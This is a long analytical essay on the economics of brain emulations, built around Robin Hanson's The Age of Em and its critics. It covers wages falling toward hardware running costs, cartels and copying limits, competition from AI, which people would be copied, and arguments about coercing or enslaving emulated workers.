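In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also makes an overall estimate: he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and supporting utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. If every tweak worked on every person, there would be a million variants, so most trades should have several nearly equal competitors. Under this estimate, if the cost is $0.60 an hour, wages could be up to about $2.40. The uncertainty about the running cost itself is much larger, covering a factor of more than a million.

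The formula suggests that wages in large occupations should be much closer to cost than this. A wage of $2.40 leaves $1.80 an hour for rest, training and the extra payoff, or $18,000 per copy over 10,000 hours. In a trade with 1,000 copies, that adds up to $18 million, which training and marketing could plausibly cost. In a trade with a million copies, it would be $18 billion, and rivals would surely compete for it.

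A reader on Overcoming Bias thought that even a small margin could not last. The reader argued that owners of computer time will auction it whenever it becomes available. Many emulations would give up everything they earn to go on existing, so the price will rise until it equals the wage. If any emulation earns more than that, a similar one, perhaps its own copy, will offer to do the work for a cent less.

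Hanson replied that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing and takes a share of their wages in return. A member may spin off a copy to fill a new job only if the job pays enough to cover that share, so the copy can't agree to work for bare subsistence. Clans without such contracts fail to recover their costs and go bankrupt. The reader asked who would enforce this. A copy choosing between death and a wage the contract forbids has little to lose by breaking the contract, and one defector who makes copies freely could destroy the margin for the whole clan.

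Hanson is right about the average trade over time, since nobody would pay for training that earned nothing back. Similarly, music and software companies can make copies for almost nothing, but they charge enough to pay for making the original. They also lose sales to pirates, which is the reader's point. How much of the margin remains depends on how well clans can stop runaway and stolen copies from finding work, and Hanson's reply doesn't settle that.

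Even if the margin persists, the worker may not get it. When another reader asked why a clan would spend its share on leisure for its members, Hanson said he was calculating how much the clan could spend, and agreed that it isn't obvious how the clan would spend the money. Work in a trade could earn four times the running cost while the copies doing it lived on little more than that cost.

### While computers are scarce

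The first emulations will probably be too expensive to lower anyone's wages. In the blog debate that included *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008), the economist James Miller imagined a group spending $300 million to rent $3 billion worth of hardware for 1,000 hours. If the emulation ran at a tenth of human speed, as Miller thought it might, each subjective hour would cost $3 million.

Once the running cost falls below what workers earn, every additional copy is profitable, so everyone wants suitable computers at once and factories can't make enough. Suppose a computer that can run one copy costs $14,000 to produce, and employers will pay $30 an hour for the copy's work. At 4,380 hours a year, the copy earns $131,400, or $360 a day. That covers the computer's production cost in about 39 days, and the electricity costs less than a dollar a day.

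The copy keeps little of the $30 because nearly all of it goes to hardware rent. Copying the software costs almost nothing, so any number of equally good copies could do the job if they had a computer to run on, and they bid up the rent by competing for computers. An employer that owns its computers faces the same cost, because it gives up the rent it could have charged somebody else. Hanson made the general point in the same debate that the opportunity cost of a product is the revenue its owner could get by selling or renting it to others, whatever it cost to produce. While the shortage lasts, the wage therefore depends on how much an extra worker is worth to employers and hardly at all on the $14,000 production cost.

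So the owners of computers collect the surplus. Anyone who bought a machine for $14,000 before the shortage makes a large profit. Later buyers pay much more, and the gain goes to the companies that make the machines. Suppose a machine brings in $131,400 a year, and buyers expect computer prices to fall 90% in that year as new factories open. If they could otherwise earn 5% interest, owning the machine for the year costs them 95% of its price, so they would pay about $138,000 for it. If they expected prices to fall only 30%, they would pay about $375,000.

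An important exception occurs when a single company controls the only emulation that can do the work and computers are still easy to buy. The emulation is then the scarce item, so the company keeps the surplus. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that the first group with cost-effective emulations would have good reason to keep the technology to itself for a while, since selling it would bring in competitors and drive down returns. Once several companies have good emulations, most of the surplus should move to the owners of hardware.

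As new factories produce more computers, more copies can work, but the work left for them is less valuable, so pay falls. At 5% interest and a 30% yearly fall in computer prices, owning the $14,000 machine costs $4,900 a year, and running it continuously uses about $280 of electricity. Together, these come to $1.18 for each of the 4,380 hours worked in a year. When hourly pay has fallen from $30 to $1.18, a new computer only just covers its costs, and it takes nearly three years to repay its price instead of 39 days.

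From then on, the wage follows the cost of making computers, as it eventually does in Hanson's growth model. If hardware prices fell another 30%, the $1.18 would fall to about 85 cents.

The example includes only the price of processing. If a copy needed hundreds of servers to hold its synapses, as today's memory prices suggest, running it at human speed would cost far more than $30 an hour, and neither the shortage nor the fall in wages would begin until hardware became much cheaper.

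### Cartels, copying limits and minimum wages

Workers have often kept wages up by agreeing not to undercut one another, and copies of one person might be unusually good at this. Shulman argued that copying is an easy way to build "cartels with an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale". A project could choose loyal people to scan, test how their copies behave under pressure, and regularly use saved versions to replace copies whose values had drifted. Shulman also pointed out that a company would earn much more from emulations who could hold a cartel together, so companies seeking profit might prefer to scan such people.

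Hanson expected companies to choose people who would stay sane as emulations and earn high wages, and he doubted that such people would be pathologically loyal. He noted that twins fight and that groups of ideologues split into factions.

Loyalty within a clan is not enough to keep wages up. If ten clans can do a job, all ten have to hold out for the higher wage, and so does every clan that could learn the job on borrowed money. Betrayal is also far more rewarding for a clan than for a human strikebreaker, who fills only one post, because the clan can copy itself to fill every post in the trade. Cartels therefore look most plausible early on, while one or two companies control all the good emulations, and much less plausible once hundreds of clans compete.

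Governments could limit copying instead. A quota would keep wages high, but the copies would not necessarily benefit. If the law allowed only 10,000 emulated lawyers, would-be copies would bid for permits just as they bid for scarce computers, and whoever held the permits would collect the difference between the wage and the cost of a copy. If employers instead had to pay a tax of 50 cents for each hour a copy worked, the hourly cost of labor would rise by 50 cents, and the government would get the money. Hanson thought that if politicians had to act, it would be better to tax copies than to forbid them, and to give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose out.

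*Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a proposal to treat each clan as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income however many copies it contained. A clan that multiplied would have to split its share among more copies. This could protect the incomes of clans that stayed small, but it would do little for wages, because the clans that multiplied would still supply cheap labor to everyone. Another participant replied that most copies would probably live in those crowded clans, with few resources each. The proposal also needs an authority strong enough to stop efficient clans from taking resources from the others.

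A minimum wage would, in principle, give the money directly to the workers. It would have to apply per subjective hour, or a copy running at 1,000 times human speed could do months of work for an hour's pay. According to io9, Hanson thinks that places with high minimum wages would lose business to places without them, and that businesspeople would be more eager to evade the minimum by using hidden copies of themselves the further it was above the market wage.

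Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* uses a numerical example to show the temptation to keep hidden, unpaid copies. If an emulation costs $10 a year and the market wage is $100, such a copy earns its owner $90 a year. Hanson thought that detecting these copies could require continual inspection of every object that might contain a computer, and he preferred to let wages fall until the temptation was small.

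How easily an inspector could find hidden copies depends on how much power their hardware uses. A copy that needs 400 watts could run in a cupboard, but one that needs 700 servers to hold its synapses could draw more than eight megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, and an inspector could find it from its electricity bill. Minimum wages and copying limits would therefore get harder to enforce as the cost of running an emulation fell.

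### Living on a subsistence wage

For most people in history, a subsistence wage has meant a real danger of hunger, because they could barely afford food. When a reader of Econlib (2016) asked what all these emulations would be producing, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces the minimum required to subsist, which for emulations means things like computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

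If the copy can pay for those, its virtual body need never be hungry or ill. Hanson, quoted in io9, said that even spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain, though that depends on how much processing the brain needs. He also expected poverty to be less humiliating than it is in rich countries, because most other emulations would be equally poor. In a review, Bayesian Investor suggests that one could just as plausibly call emulations rich people with high living expenses, and doubts that any objective unit of value could decide between the two descriptions.

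Competition might still make emulations' lives less comfortable. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* argued that if pleasant surroundings distracted emulations from their work, those who didn't care about them would win the jobs. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not be too distracting but thought they could still be luxurious. Time off would be more expensive to provide, because an hour of leisure uses as much brain hardware as an hour of work.

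A poor emulation has to fear losing its computer. The reader on Overcoming Bias who objected to Hanson's margin imagined emulations working at full capacity just to live another minute. In that scenario, any emulation a dollar short at the next auction of computer time would stop running. Cheap virtual comforts don't reduce that risk. Savings or a clan that supported its members between jobs would help, but both require some income above bare subsistence.

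Caplan also worried on Econlib that although an emulation may not need to feel pain, its creators could threaten it with pain to make it work harder. Hanson had argued in the book that pain is probably a poor motivator in advanced jobs, since employers hardly ever use it today. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution partly drove even Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did some of the most advanced work of their time. The objection is strongest if emulations are slaves, since a free copy with other offers could leave an employer who hurt it.

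## Testing whether demand for emulated labor holds up

Once a few competing clans are willing to make copies, pay falls toward the cost of running a copy. How many copies that takes depends on demand for their work. If employers have well-paid work for billions of extra lawyers and engineers, pay could stay far above the running cost until factories had built billions of computers. If useful work runs out sooner, pay falls to the running cost while emulations are still a small part of the economy. If something else can do the work for less than an emulation costs to run, nobody will make the copies.

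In the bakery, demand for labor came down to how many loaves one more baker would add. For a whole economy, economists use a production function, which gives total output for any combination of inputs. The usual first choice is the Cobb–Douglas function, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, and K is capital, such as ovens and buildings. W is a fixed factor, an input such as land or ore whose supply cannot grow with the economy. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling every input doubles output. In a competitive market, each exponent is also the share of income that goes to its input. If a is 0.6, workers receive 60% of output, and the wage is 0.6 × Y/L.

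### A hundred times as much labor

Suppose copying multiplies labor by 100 before anyone can build more ovens, offices or roads. With a labor share of 0.6, output rises by a factor of 100 to the power 0.6, or about 16. Total pay rises by the same factor but is split among 100 times as many workers, so each earns about 16% of the old wage.

If capital also grows 100-fold and land's share of output is 0.1, output rises by a factor of 100 to the power 0.9, or about 63, and the wage falls only to about 63% of its old level. Landowners do best, because they own the same land and still receive a tenth of output, which is now 63 times as large. A 58% improvement in technology would cancel the fall in the wage, compared with a sixfold improvement in the first case.

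The two cases differ greatly in how much labor must grow before emulations earn only a subsistence wage. In an earlier example, pay started at $30 an hour and a copy cost $1.18 for each hour it worked. If only labor grows, pay falls to $1.18 when there is about 3,300 times as much labor. If capital grows in step with labor, it takes more than 100 trillion times as much. A quick fall to subsistence therefore requires labor to grow much faster than the things it works with.

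Labor's share of income is a poor guide to any of this. In both cases, workers as a group receive the same share as before, but each of them is poorer. Labor's share can also fall while workers' total income holds steady. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, discusses an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economics team in which AI makes GDP in 2030 32.4% higher than it would otherwise be and cuts labor's share from 60% to 45.2%. Total labor income hardly changes, because the larger GDP offsets the smaller share. But those workers are humans, whose number changes little in a few years, while copying can increase the number of emulated workers much faster.

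### Whether capital keeps up

An investor with $14,000 can buy a computer to run another emulated baker, or $14,000 worth of ovens. If the baker earns $30 an hour, the computer pays for itself in about 39 days, and few ovens pay for themselves that quickly. Investors would therefore keep buying computers until there were so many bakers per oven that the two investments earned the same return.

*Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon 2019) compares how two kinds of robot affect wages. An additive robot does the same work as a human, so total labor is R + H, the number of robots plus the number of humans. A multiplicative robot makes each worker more productive, so total labor is (1 + R) × H. Hoon assumed that owners can instantly turn conventional machines into robots and back. In this model, the wage drops as soon as additive robots become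 profitable and never recovers, even though capital and consumption keep growing. It stays low because investors keep robots and other machines in a fixed proportion, which prevents the amount of equipment per worker from returning to its earlier level. Multiplicative robots may lower the wage at first, but it then rises steadily.

An emulation is about as additive as a machine can be. If labor's share is 60%, capital's is 40%, and the computers that run emulations wear out as fast as other equipment, a copy running on a $14,000 computer would work with about $9,300 of other equipment. That is a small fraction of what a worker in a rich country uses today.

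In Hoon's model, additive robots also permanently raise the interest rate, and a higher interest rate makes computers more expensive to own. At 50% interest instead of 5%, the $1.18 becomes $2.62. A wage floor calculated at today's interest rates is therefore probably too low for an economy full of emulations.

Nobody can quickly turn a railroad into a data center. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) contrasts the US rail network, which would take a huge planning effort to double, with the world's computing capacity, which doubles every few years. At first, then, the economy would resemble the case in which only labor grows. Hoon found that investment in factories and other slow-to-build structures would later raise wages again. After that, fixed factors could still slowly push wages down.

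The evidence on existing robots is mixed. Hoon cites Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found that robots raised both productivity and wages in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages in local US labor markets by 0.25% to 0.5%. But a welder displaced by a robot could look for work that no robot did, and emulations could do that work too.

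### Tasks that still need people

Most automation reaches some tasks long before others. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which it suggests measuring by the computation a machine needs. In its model, people can do every task, and machines can do those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is worth little without more of the others.

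Wages can collapse while nearly a quarter of tasks still require people. Suppose an economy has a million workers and enough machines to do the work of three million more. While machines can do only half the tasks, they are all used on that half, and labor for the other half is scarce and well paid. Once machines can do 75% of the tasks, the million workers are just enough to do the remaining 25% in balance with the rest. If automation goes any further, some workers have to move into tasks that machines also do, where they earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work. Wages in the remaining human tasks fall to the same level, because the displaced workers compete for those jobs too.

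If the machines could do the work of nine million people, this would happen at 90% instead of 75%. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulation of a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

In the long run, wages depend on whether task complexity has a limit. If it has none, and enough of the work is very complex, people always have something well paid to do and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually do every task. In simulations where this takes 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.

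Emulation belongs to the case with a limit, because a brain has finite processing power. A faithful emulation can do every mental task its original could, so once emulations are cheap to run, machines become able to do all the remaining mental tasks at once. Humans could not move to harder work, because an emulation of the person best at it could do it too.

Physical work might hold out longer. *Justified Posteriors*, an economics podcast, discussed a model co-written by Konrad Kording that separates an intelligence sector from a physical one. Output and wages level off even as AI grows without limit. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of thinking (T) and physical work (P):

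Y = 2 / (1/T + 1/P)

If thinking (T) and physical work (P) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising T to 100 while P stays at 1 raises output to 1.98, and no amount of thinking can raise it above 2. Pay for an hour of thinking falls to 0.04% of its old level, while pay for physical work nearly quadruples. In a Cobb–Douglas economy with equal shares, pay for thinking would fall only to 10% of its old level, because thinking could replace physical work much more easily. How far pay falls for emulations in virtual offices therefore depends heavily on how quickly factories can supply robot bodies for other emulations to operate.

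### Pay measured in computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the extreme case in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any job given enough computing capacity, and that capacity grows indefinitely. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck when output can keep growing only if that work also expands or becomes immensely valuable. Producing energy and advancing science may be examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality, the arts and academic economics, is supplementary. Producers eventually automate all the bottlenecks, since otherwise they would combine more and more of some kinds of work with a fixed amount of others. They may leave some supplementary work to people.

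From then on, an hour of human work is worth what the computing it saves would cost. If replacing an accountant takes 1 PFLOP/s, which rents for $60 an hour, the accountant can earn up to $60 an hour. People whose work nobody has automated earn less than the computing to replace them would cost, because otherwise somebody would automate their work.

Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI, which seems to contradict the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe. The rent on computers explains much of the difference. Today 1 PFLOP/s costs about $0.60 an hour, but if it could do an accountant's job, it would rent for far more. In Restrepo's model, only computing is scarce in the long run, so each unit of it earns the same amount however many units there are. Human wages level off while the economy keeps growing. An emulation would benefit little from these higher wages, since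 it would have to pay the high rent on the computer it runs on.

Labor's share of income still goes to zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, using an estimate from 2023. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each add up to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, or 8,000 times as much. If computers reached 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, humans would account for 1% of the total and could earn at most 1% of income.

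Adding a fixed factor makes the outlook worse. Barnett thinks innovation by AGI could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy push wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages then could not stay below human subsistence, because people starved and labor became scarcer. Machines that cost less to keep than a human would remove that floor, and they could also bid land away from farming.

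Barnett guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. These probabilities are personal judgments, not outputs of the model, and they concern only wages. Barnett expects that people could still live well on investments, government support or charity.

Economists often reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. As Barnett points out, that gives people something useful to do but doesn't guarantee that it pays enough to buy food. Suppose a human can bake 10 loaves or draft one contract an hour, while an emulation with robot arms can bake 20 loaves or draft ten contracts. The human gives up a tenth of a contract for each loaf and the emulation gives up half a contract, so the human has the comparative advantage in baking. But if the emulation and its arms cost $0.60 an hour,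 it can bake a loaf for 3 cents. The human can't charge more than that, and so earns at most 30 cents an hour.

### Services that buyers want only from humans

Some buyers may insist on a biological human whatever the price. Restrepo doubts this preference will protect much work, because enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. Restrepo's example is a system that is as good as the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Few parents would refuse a sick child better treatment just because a machine provided it.

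That is persuasive for medicine, where people mostly want to get well. It is less persuasive for a priest or a judge, where people care who does the job. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* also challenges the idea that labor's share will fall to zero.

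Even a small share of spending on services that only biological humans can provide could keep their average wage from falling. Suppose total income grows 63-fold, as in the earlier example, and the number of human workers stays the same. If people spend 10% of total income on these services, the average human wage rises about tenfold. If they spend only 1%, it still rises by 5%.

The disagreement with Restrepo is partly about whether that share would last. If people always spent 1% of their income on human priests and musicians, those services would keep growing more valuable and would count as bottlenecks, which Restrepo assumes machines can relieve. Most of the customers for these services would be people who own land or capital, because emulations on a subsistence wage would spend nearly all of it on computers, energy and space.

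Emulations could share in this demand only if buyers wanted a worker with a human mind and didn't need one with a human body. Someone who wants to confess to a person who has felt guilt might accept an emulated priest but not a chatbot. A court might accept an emulated judge, or its rules might require a living one.

### AI that does the job for less

All these models treat AGI and emulations as the same kind of machine, one that can do a person's work. The early emulation forecasts did not have to consider competition between them, because they assumed emulations would arrive first. Hanson told Gizmodo that he had asked veteran AI researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way to human abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argued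 that even if emulations took many centuries, they would still come before human-level AI built by the usual methods.

General AI already does paid mental work, while nobody has yet emulated even a worm. An emulation can therefore earn no more for a job than the cheapest AI able to do it. Suppose an emulation takes one subjective hour to review a contract, at a running cost of 60 cents. If an AI can review it equally well for 5 cents, no client will pay the emulation more than that, and its owner will lose 55 cents on every contract. The wage has to cover the running cost but can't exceed the price of AI, so emulations will do only the jobs for which AI's price is higher than their running cost. Competition from AI would mostly reduce the number of emulations rather than the pay of those that still had work.

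Cheaper computers would not close the cost gap between emulations and AI, because both run on them. If an AI needs a twelfth as much hardware as an emulation to review a contract, it will still cost a twelfth as much after hardware prices fall by 99%. Emulations start at a disadvantage because they have to reproduce a brain in enough detail to preserve a particular person, whether or not the job uses that detail. Research showing which details an emulation could leave out might also help engineers build better AI.

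Hanson answered a version of this objection about three years after the book, in the blog post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He argued that new technologies often fail to displace old ones completely; people still walk, build with wood and wear wool. Mental work is extremely varied, and so are brains and software, so he expected each to remain better at some tasks for a long time. Emulations would also share software's big advantage over humans, hardware that keeps improving. He expected them to take back many jobs that humans had recently lost to computers. He thought brains were unusually well integrated, whereas ordinary software consists of separate modules that are quicker to build but decay faster.

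On this view, the scenario would still be pretty relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income. Hanson put the unconditional chance that his analysis would be a useful guide at 5% or more in the book, and raised it to 80% in the post. He called it "pretty crazy" to think that one team would suddenly invent a system better than everything else at nearly all mental tasks.

He was right that no single team would have general AI to itself. But the argument from variety is strongest against a collection of narrow tools, each suited to a few tasks. A general model can write a contract, a computer program and a sales letter, so one improvement can make it cheaper or better at all three. Emulations might also take back jobs that went to software only because humans were expensive, but not jobs that software did better or with less computing.

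### The jobs that might be left

The safest jobs for emulations would be those that depend on a particular person, because an AI trained on records would miss whatever that person never wrote down. A company may want its founder's judgment, or the memory of the only engineer who knows why a plant has an odd set of valves. Such work could pay very well, but a company would need only a few copies of each person.

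Distrust of AI could add to the demand for emulated labor. Barnett expects people to hesitate before letting AGI make management and government decisions, because they will doubt that it is reliable and safe. They might more readily accept an emulation of a respected official, which could check the work of many AI systems if it ran fast enough. This demand would last until people trusted AI enough to stop paying for the supervision.

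There may also be tasks at which brains remain better value than AI, as Hanson predicted. Nobody can list them yet, because the running cost of an emulation is uncertain. There would be few such tasks if an emulation cost a few hundred dollars per subjective hour, as today's memory prices imply, but there could be many if it cost less than a cent. If several clans could do the work, their pay would still fall toward the running cost, but they would make up a much smaller part of the economy than Hanson described.

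Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. About ten years after his book came out, he said in an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that he now fears the scenario will arrive later than he had hoped. He attributes the delay to cultural decline rather than to AI. He thinks a few huge cultures have replaced hundreds of thousands of small ones, leaving too little competition to weed out harmful values, and that today's civilization will probably shrink before anyone builds emulations.

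In the same interview, he acknowledged that emulations are not obviously the first kind of AI people will get, but still saw a "substantial chance" that they would be the first to reach human level. That is harder to believe than it was in 2016, unless "human level" means matching people at practically everything. He also defended the book more modestly, arguing that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1% chance deserves one.

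## Predicting who is copied and on what terms they work

A firm that wants the world's best contract lawyer today has to outbid everyone else for a few hours of that lawyer's time. If the lawyer is an emulation, every firm can hire a copy. The best lawyer may be only about 3% better than the runner-up, which adds almost nothing to the wage. But if clients care only about price, that small lead is enough for the best lawyer's clan, meaning all the copies of that lawyer, to get all the work.

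### How many clans share the work

Few real markets are that lopsided. In *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson used a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods as a guide. In 83% of the product categories with a reliable estimate, a few big brands had most of the sales, but no brand had more than 75%. He expected a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way. Most emulations would come from a few hundred well-known clans, and probably no clan would make up more than a third of the total.

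Hanson's other estimates range from a few dozen clans in the 1994 essay to a thousand in *The Age of Em*. The low estimate applies if scanning a brain costs far more than copying one, or if computers are cheap enough to run the first emulations fast. Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen people might then fill nearly every job, because they would have more experience and a track record.

The brand figures help estimate how many clans would lead a single occupation, but are little help in estimating the total across occupations. If there are 1,000 occupations and three clans lead each one, the total could be anywhere from three to 3,000, depending on how many trades one person can excel at. Hanson expects familiarity to keep the number down, since everybody would know how a "John" works and would be warier of a stranger. But a million copies of one person tend to think alike, which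 he counts as a drawback in creative trades.

### What the most copied people are like

A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million. Hanson compares this group to Olympic gold medalists, billionaires and heads of state, and predicts their character from the traits associated with productivity today. They should tend to be smart, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable, calm, married, religious and early risers. Most would be at least 50 subjective years old, near the peak of their careers.

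In a talk about the book, Hanson called predictions of this sort weak, and the evidence supports that judgment. *Personality influences individual productivity and wages* describes an experiment in which conscientious and emotionally stable people earned more, as Hanson would expect. But extraversion was associated with higher productivity among men and lower productivity among women.

Even a reliable correlation is little help in predicting the traits of any one clan. Suppose conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, and both follow a bell curve. The most productive 1,000 people would on average be more conscientious than about 85% of humanity, but roughly one in seven of them would be less conscientious than the average person, and any of those might have a billion copies.

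Hanson also expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, which is within human experience. *Caplan on Age of Em* cites averages of 68 to 75 hours a week for men in the United States, France and Germany between about 1820 and 1850, and six 12-hour days make 72 hours. With task copies, long hours need not feel long. Hanson's talk describes an emulated plumber who remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. Each day, 1,000 copies of the plumber did a two-hour job, and only one went on to the next day.

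The other 999 copies have to accept ending, or at least retiring. Hanson compares a task copy to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will erase the evening from memory. That person could think "I am about to die" or "I won't remember this tomorrow". He expects competition to favor people who think the second, because they will take profitable short jobs that others refuse. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, sees a huge potential source of conflict in this arrangement, since every task copy would be a fully aware person. Hanson's argument explains the decision to make a copy better than it predicts how the copy will feel two hours later, though a clan whose copies refused to stop would soon lose customers.

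### Lenders prefer undemanding workers

Competition also favors people who will accept worse terms. If pay falls to $8 an hour, copies of a lawyer who needs $20 default on their loans, while copies of an equally good lawyer who accepts $5 keep up their payments. In the 1994 essay, Hanson therefore expected lenders to seek out capable people with "extreme and pliable values". Each copy starts with the same values as its original, so copies of a few such people could soon make up most of the population.

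Emulations would not necessarily become as poor as possible. Hanson expected the winners to be those who earned the best long-run return, which meant giving up comforts that didn't help them work. Those who made copies just because they liked having more of themselves around would multiply for a while and then run out of money.

Hanson also foresaw a nastier way to get pliable workers. Somebody could restart an emulation from the same saved state again and again, trying drugs or even torture until its values changed. He thought people vary enough to make this unnecessary, but that somebody would probably do it if it worked.

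### Caplan's case for docile slaves

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thinks the selection would go much further. In a review of the book, he asked why anyone wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan told him the entire analysis depends on who gets emulated.

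Caplan (2016) argued that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect. Most people would not see them as human, so they wouldn't count as human in law either. The humans who made the first emulations would decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. With no law or conscience to stop them, these humans would do whatever paid best.

On this view, slavery would be profitable because owners could use copies to learn how much a worker can do. Owners in the past had to guess. Caplan describes an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, and so has to kill nine slaves out of ten. To avoid such waste, owners often added money and better treatment to their threats. An owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies, frighten them into working as hard as they can, and record their output. The owner could then set every later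 copy a quota that it was known to be able to meet.

Docile people would be more profitable still, because the owner wouldn't have to spend anything on frightening them. Caplan (2016) adds that a worker's ability to quit greatly affects who gets the income, and that people would treat emulations worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. Since owners would have picked them for docility, emulations would be unlikely to rebel. Caplan doubts that they would be conscious, and so considers this a great outcome for humans.

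The claim about sympathy is a guess about public opinion, and Caplan supports it mainly with episodes of *The Twilight Zone*. A reader objected that emulations could beg for their lives and contact their government representatives.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered that slavery has been uncommon even in highly competitive societies. In *The Future of Slavery*, his review of the economic literature, he put slaves at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected the figure for the Southern states to between 25% (in Tennessee) and 57% (in South Carolina). Slaves could therefore be most of the workforce where the law allowed slavery and the crops suited it.

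Hanson also doubted that docility is worth much. He found no data on docile slaves, although there is similar evidence from the American South, where buyers paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away. But choosing the docile means passing over better workers. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve among 10 billion people and is unrelated to docility, and that each extra unit of ability raises productivity by the same percentage, so that the best worker produces four to five times as much as the median. If an owner considers only the most docile 1%, the best worker available is about 16% less productive than the best overall. If the owner considers the most docile 10%, the loss is about 8%.

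Those are large sacrifices when a 3% lead can win all the work, so docile copies would have to need much less supervision to make up for them. Willingness to work long hours is easier to justify. A resting copy still occupies its computer, so one that works 12 hours a day costs 17% less per hour worked than one that works 10. Competition therefore seems more likely to favor copies that work long hours than docile ones.

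Another reply, in Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, is that because the first scans destroy the brain, the first people scanned either expect decent treatment or die against their will. He imagines successful professionals who volunteer in a world that forbids slavery. However, he concedes that if the law later changed, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every slave job. The first people scanned also might not be able to bargain. According to a footnote to the 1994 essay, many could be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get.

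### Where coercion has paid

Whether slaves would do good work depends on the task. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished tasks that mostly need effort from tasks that mostly need care. Fear makes people work harder but clumsier, and somebody has to watch them. Fear therefore suits hauling ore, while rewards get better results from a craftsman. At the silver mines of Potosí in the Andes, forced laborers carried and ground the ore, and the skilled men who cut it were free. Ironworks staffed by slaves in Maryland and Virginia seem to have relied more on bonuses than on whipping.

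Slave owners also had to consider revenge. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South worked with about $200 worth of equipment, animals and other property that carelessness or spite could ruin, an eighth of the price of a prime field hand. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements were worth about as much as the slave who tended them, so it was risky to make that slave angry. Most emulated work would resemble the vineyard, because an angry engineer could do a great deal of damage in an hour of work that costs 60 cents.

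This supports Hanson's view that pain is a poor way to manage skilled workers. The Soviet nuclear program is still Caplan's best counterexample, but it is only one case, and nobody knows how well its scientists would have done without fear of execution.

Owners might keep slaves even if free workers produced more for society. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan 2023) argues that American slavery was inefficient and that emancipation brought substantial gains to the economy as a whole. Most owners still freed no one, because their profits did not reflect the harm to slaves. Hanson expects debt to work better than ownership for most emulations, since a debtor can choose a suitable job and stays motivated. Replacing ownership with debt requires a willing owner or a law that compels it.

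### Coercing a worker who has a backup

In the mid-1850s, an enslaved prime field hand cost more than $1,200, according to Econlib, and an owner who killed one lost that whole sum. The owner of an emulation with a recent backup would lose only what the copy had learned since the backup, so killing it would be a cheap punishment. Pain would still frighten emulations, but killing might not frighten them much if competition had favored people who think of a copy's end as forgetting.

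Backups also reduce the danger of revenge. A slave beaten on Monday could cut down the vines on Tuesday, but an emulation mistreated on Monday and then restored from Sunday's backup would have no grudge. It would also have lost everything it learned on Monday, which hardly matters for a one-hour task but matters a lot if it is getting to know a customer.

Caplan's argument about quotas is also strongest for short, standard jobs. The investor Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that a trial shows what copies can do only if the real work is fairly uniform. Hanson expects task copies to do most of the work, in jobs that often last about an hour. By his own forecast, then, much of the workforce would do the kind of work in which coercion is easiest.

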